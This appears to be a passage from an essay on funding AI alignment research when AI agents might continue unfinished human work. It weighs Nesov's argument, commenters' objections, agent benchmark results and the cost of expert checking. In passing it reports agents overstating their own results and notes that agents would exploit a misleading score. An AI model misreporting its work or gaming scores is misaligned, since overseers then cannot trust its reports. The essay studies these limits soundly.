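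The length of grants affects how much damage a crash would do. A portfolio of 400 one-year grants may be very broad, but every grant comes up for renewal within a year of the crash, so many research directions could lose funding at once. Multi-year grants paid in advance would give researchers time to finish their work or find another funder.

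## How AI systems that do research change the choice

A funder with a three-year horizon would normally turn down a theory that needs ten years of work. Vladimir Nesov argued in April 2025 that this could be a mistake, because AI systems might finish what people had started. His short post, *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, reaches that conclusion in four steps:

1. AI systems that can help with alignment research, or do it alone, may appear before or during takeoff, when AI progress becomes extremely fast.
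2. People can direct these systems better along a line of research that somebody already partly understands. They can also choose better between such lines.
3. Research done now therefore adds to the directions that people could hand over. Without any unfinished agendas, they would have to rely more completely on the AI's own judgement about what to study.
4. Partial progress on a slow direction is therefore valuable even if people could never have finished it in time.

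Nesov had agent foundations and decision theory in mind. Research on control and the interpretability of language models may be useful sooner, so it depends less on AI to continue it later. Ord's case for five-year projects relied on the chance that AI arrives late, whereas Nesov's argument would apply even if everyone knew that AI would arrive in three years.

### How much an unfinished theory is worth

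Charbel-Raphaël, commenting on Nesov's post, agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory was probably better than nothing. But he guessed that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful, and it takes time away from monitoring current models or working on policy.

He gave no calculation, but ordinary doubts can easily add up to a factor of ten. Suppose a theory would have a 30% chance of success if people had all the time they needed. On a short horizon, its value depends on four other guesses:

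- There is a 60% chance that a capable AI arrives while there is still time to use its results.
- There is a 50% chance that somebody sets it to work on this theory.
- There is a 50% chance that people can tell whether the result is right.
- The earlier human work raises the AI's own chance of success from 10% to 30%.

The human work then adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3 percentage points, a tenth of the original 30. If the AI could reach 25% without help, the work would add only 0.75 points. If the AI were too weak to continue the theory, the work would add nothing. Unfinished research is therefore most valuable to systems that can continue it but could not have started it. Nobody knows how long such systems will be the best available. It may be only a few months if AI soon speeds up its own development.

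Charbel-Raphaël also worried that flawed research could entrench bad ideas. If a sound theory raises the AI's chance of success from 10% to 30% and an unsound one lowers it to zero, sharing the theory helps only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being sound. He would rather give future systems less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or verification. Nesov's third step is a partial answer to this worry, since an AI without human guidance might also start from a bad idea. Researchers could also give the AI several theories that rest on different assumptions, if someone can compare the results.

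### Who would run the work, and whether to trust it

Nikola Jurkovic, who now works at METR, pointed out that someone has to choose to put AI labour into a research direction. If the leaders of AI companies make that choice, a theory they do not respect will probably make no progress. He concluded that researchers should build credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. He also thought they should prepare to supervise large numbers of agents and postpone heavy engineering until it takes little effort.

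Wentworth thought company leaders would matter little, because no company had a lasting lead and outsiders could run their own agendas on nearly the best models as long as one company kept selling access. He advised researchers to learn to use AI well instead of trying to persuade the companies.

Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies would still have far more computing power, and would spend most of it on their own research once that research was automated. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research at all. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models once they became too dangerous or too profitable to share. If progress sped up enough, being 90 days behind could mean using a model as outdated as GPT-2 was compared with GPT-4.

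Each side has turned out to be partly right. Outsiders can buy very strong models. But companies keep stronger ones for themselves and use perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power on them, according to a comment by Peter Wildeford quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Even the public models are expensive to use as heavily as the AI companies do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days. A group of six working at this rate would spend $10.8 million on agents in three years, on top of its other costs of $2.4 million to $5 million. A funder with $100 million could support about seven such groups, compared with 20 to 40 without the agents, even though AI makes each experiment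 cheaper.

The AI may also be misaligned itself. A commenter called Haiku thought this was enough to make the plan fail, because the systems it relies on are untrustworthy and becoming harder to correct as they grow more powerful. Another, Kabir Kumar, objected that Nesov seemed to assume a research AI with few aims of its own. Someone else replied that current systems are like that, which is somewhat reassuring for the next year or two but not very reassuring about a system able to finish a ten-year theory.

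A commenter called Mis-Understandings replied that people should first work out how to verify an approach and whether it could work at all. On this view, people should do the research that is hardest to explain or judge themselves instead of handing it to AI, because they have less reason to trust an AI's good faith than a colleague's. David Manheim thought AI could still be useful in that research, but accepted that its work would have to meet a higher standard.

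### What research agents can do so far

OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete delegated research tasks without human intervention. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so the increase may only reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 75% failure rate on code for running finished models.

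A project is a chain of such tasks. If each has an independent 46% chance of success, an agent left alone will complete ten in a row about 0.04% of the time. If a person checks every result and sends the failures back, ten tasks take about 22 attempts, down from 43 at March's success rate. Even if the agent never failed, a careful person would still have to check ten results.

Inventing a new method is much harder for agents than carrying out a delegated task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to match a recent human-invented training method they had never seen, which lets a model learn from its own mistakes. With thousands of dollars of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better, though neither fully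 solved the task. Nesov's second step would predict this improvement, but the newer models may have done better only because they were stronger.

The closest test of handing a whole project to AI agents is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to review the results. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is facing data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments.

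The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own. But the agents judged those hypotheses on small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration across three methods, saw some promise in the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The other rejected its ideas one by one and settled for a paper about their failure. Both had more than half of their model budget left at the end.

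These agents were good at working within each direction but bad at dividing their effort between directions. PRIMESCIENTIST's agents explored more sensibly, but they had a score to guide them after every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions.

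The study does not quite test Nesov's proposal, because the researchers supplied a question without hinting at promising paths, and Nesov would supply both. *Into the Unknown* (2026) comes closer, with a benchmark that gives agents a direction chosen by an author of the original paper. A weak result on it therefore reflects how well the agent carried out the direction more than its choice of idea.

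Judgement seems to be AI systems' main weakness elsewhere too. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research needs both skills, since it lacks good tests and much of its theory is close to philosophy.

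Agents do far better on alignment problems where results can be scored. Kirgis and colleagues list a project in which parallel agents searched for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision, and beat a limited human baseline. A computer could measure the strong model's performance, so the agents could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked. But they would exploit a misleading score just as efficiently.

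### Checking as the bottleneck

Scientists in many fields already produce ideas faster than they can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. The figures are the scientists' own estimates, and most of the survey team worked for Google, which sells AI.

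Experts' time is the scarce resource when AI systems do research. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that academics asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent eight hours only checking their work would have 84 minutes for each agent workday.

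In mathematics, where the standards are clear, checking can expose a mistake in AI-generated work within a day. Alignment researchers would rarely find one so fast. On 6 October, for example, OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others.

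If a funder pays for 300 attempts at new directions, each with the $3,000 of model use that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, the total is $900,000, about the price of one small grant, before the cost of running experiments. If 1% of the attempts succeed and an expert needs two days to judge each of the 300, finding the three good results takes 600 days of expert time.

An automated reviewer that passed 90% of the good results and 10% of the bad ones would leave 32 for the expert, who would need about 65 days to check them. If it passed only 2% of the bad ones, fewer than nine would remain, and nearly a third of those would be good. Tripling the number of attempts instead of improving the reviewer would triple the expert's work.

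Nobody has shown that such a reviewer exists for alignment research. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the experts' main criticisms. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but both papers were bad, so that reviewer may reject everything. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

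Negative results need checking too. A funder who used these agents to screen a hundred directions might drop the best one because of a badly designed experiment and believe the evidence had ruled it out.

### How far cheap execution favours breadth

AI reduces the resources needed to start a direction, which is a reason to start more of them. In the earlier example, a funder had a budget of 30 units and each direction took 3 units to set up. Funding two or three directions was best, with a 58% chance of at least one success. If AI cut the set-up requirement to half a unit, funding six or seven would be best, with a 70% chance.

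If experts had time to judge only three results, the funder could still reach 67% with three directions. Most of the gain in this example comes from making each direction cheaper, and only a little comes from adding directions. Extra breadth would matter more if a typical direction were much less likely to succeed, but the experts would then have more failures to sort through.

Faster execution also shortens the serial time a project needs, but it shortens some parts more than others. A three-year project might involve 18 months of coding and experiments, 12 months of working out what to test and 6 months of checking. If agents did the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project would still take about 20 months. If they also produced so many results that checking took twice as long, it would take about 26 months.

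How much a step shortens depends on what it consists of:

- Proofs may shorten the most. OpenAI's mathematical release included formal versions of many proofs, which a computer can check. A theorist who can state a conjecture exactly may be able to hand over years of work.
- Finding the right concepts may shorten much less. Soares thought this was the slow part of alignment, and METR's results suggest that it is where models are weakest. A computer can confirm a proof without showing that the theorem is about the right thing.
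- Physical work depends on equipment and materials. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI helps less there. Most alignment experiments run on computers, so this matters less to alignment than to biology.
- Some data takes years to collect. A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of research on ageing, where people can record slow changes now for an AI to analyse later.

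Work that has to wait for events is therefore worth doing now, even for someone who expects AI to take over all other research. For instance, an alignment group could run the same tests on each new generation of models, because nobody can collect records from models that companies have already withdrawn.

### Many short starts or a few clear problems

Researchers who expect to hand over their work to AI systems can prepare in two ways. They can do a little work on many projects, giving each a narrow question, a first experiment and a way to score the result. Or they can spend much longer on a few hard problems, until the terms are defined exactly and experts agree on what would count as a solution.

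Suppose a researcher has two years before AI agents can take over the research. The researcher could start 24 projects, spending a month on each, or spend a year on each of two problems. If agents then have a 25% chance of solving each of the two problems, the chance that they solve at least one is 44%. The 24 projects are more likely to produce something equally valuable if each has more than a 2.4% chance of doing so and somebody can check them all. If there is time to check only ten, each needs more than a 5.6% chance. These thresholds assume that the projects succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely if one person started them all.

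Short starts suit today's agents when a reliable score exists, because agents can then try many variations without supervision. Where no score exists, making the problem clear is the better use of people, since this is the part that agents do badly. Several findings would strengthen the case for short starts:

- Agents write papers that the original authors would accept, given only the question.
- Automated reviewers can separate good alignment papers from bad ones in a blind test that includes both.
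- METR's staff begin to use tests that models have designed.
- OpenAI's success rate on longer tasks keeps rising when the mix of tasks stays the same.

Other evidence would favour working on a few clear problems. The most direct would come from an experiment in which some agents receive only a question and others also receive a year of unfinished human work. If the second group did much better, that would support Nesov's second step. A growing backlog of unchecked results would also favour this approach, as would a company's promise to spend a fixed share of its computing on problems that outsiders had prepared.

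Handing research over to AI systems also requires a good record of what has failed and why. Outsiders have no such record of MIRI's private programme. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, researchers should write up partial results every few months instead of waiting for a finished theory.

Agents may eventually choose good directions and define the problems themselves. Both kinds of preparation would then lose most of their value, but people would still need tests to show whether the agents' answers were right.
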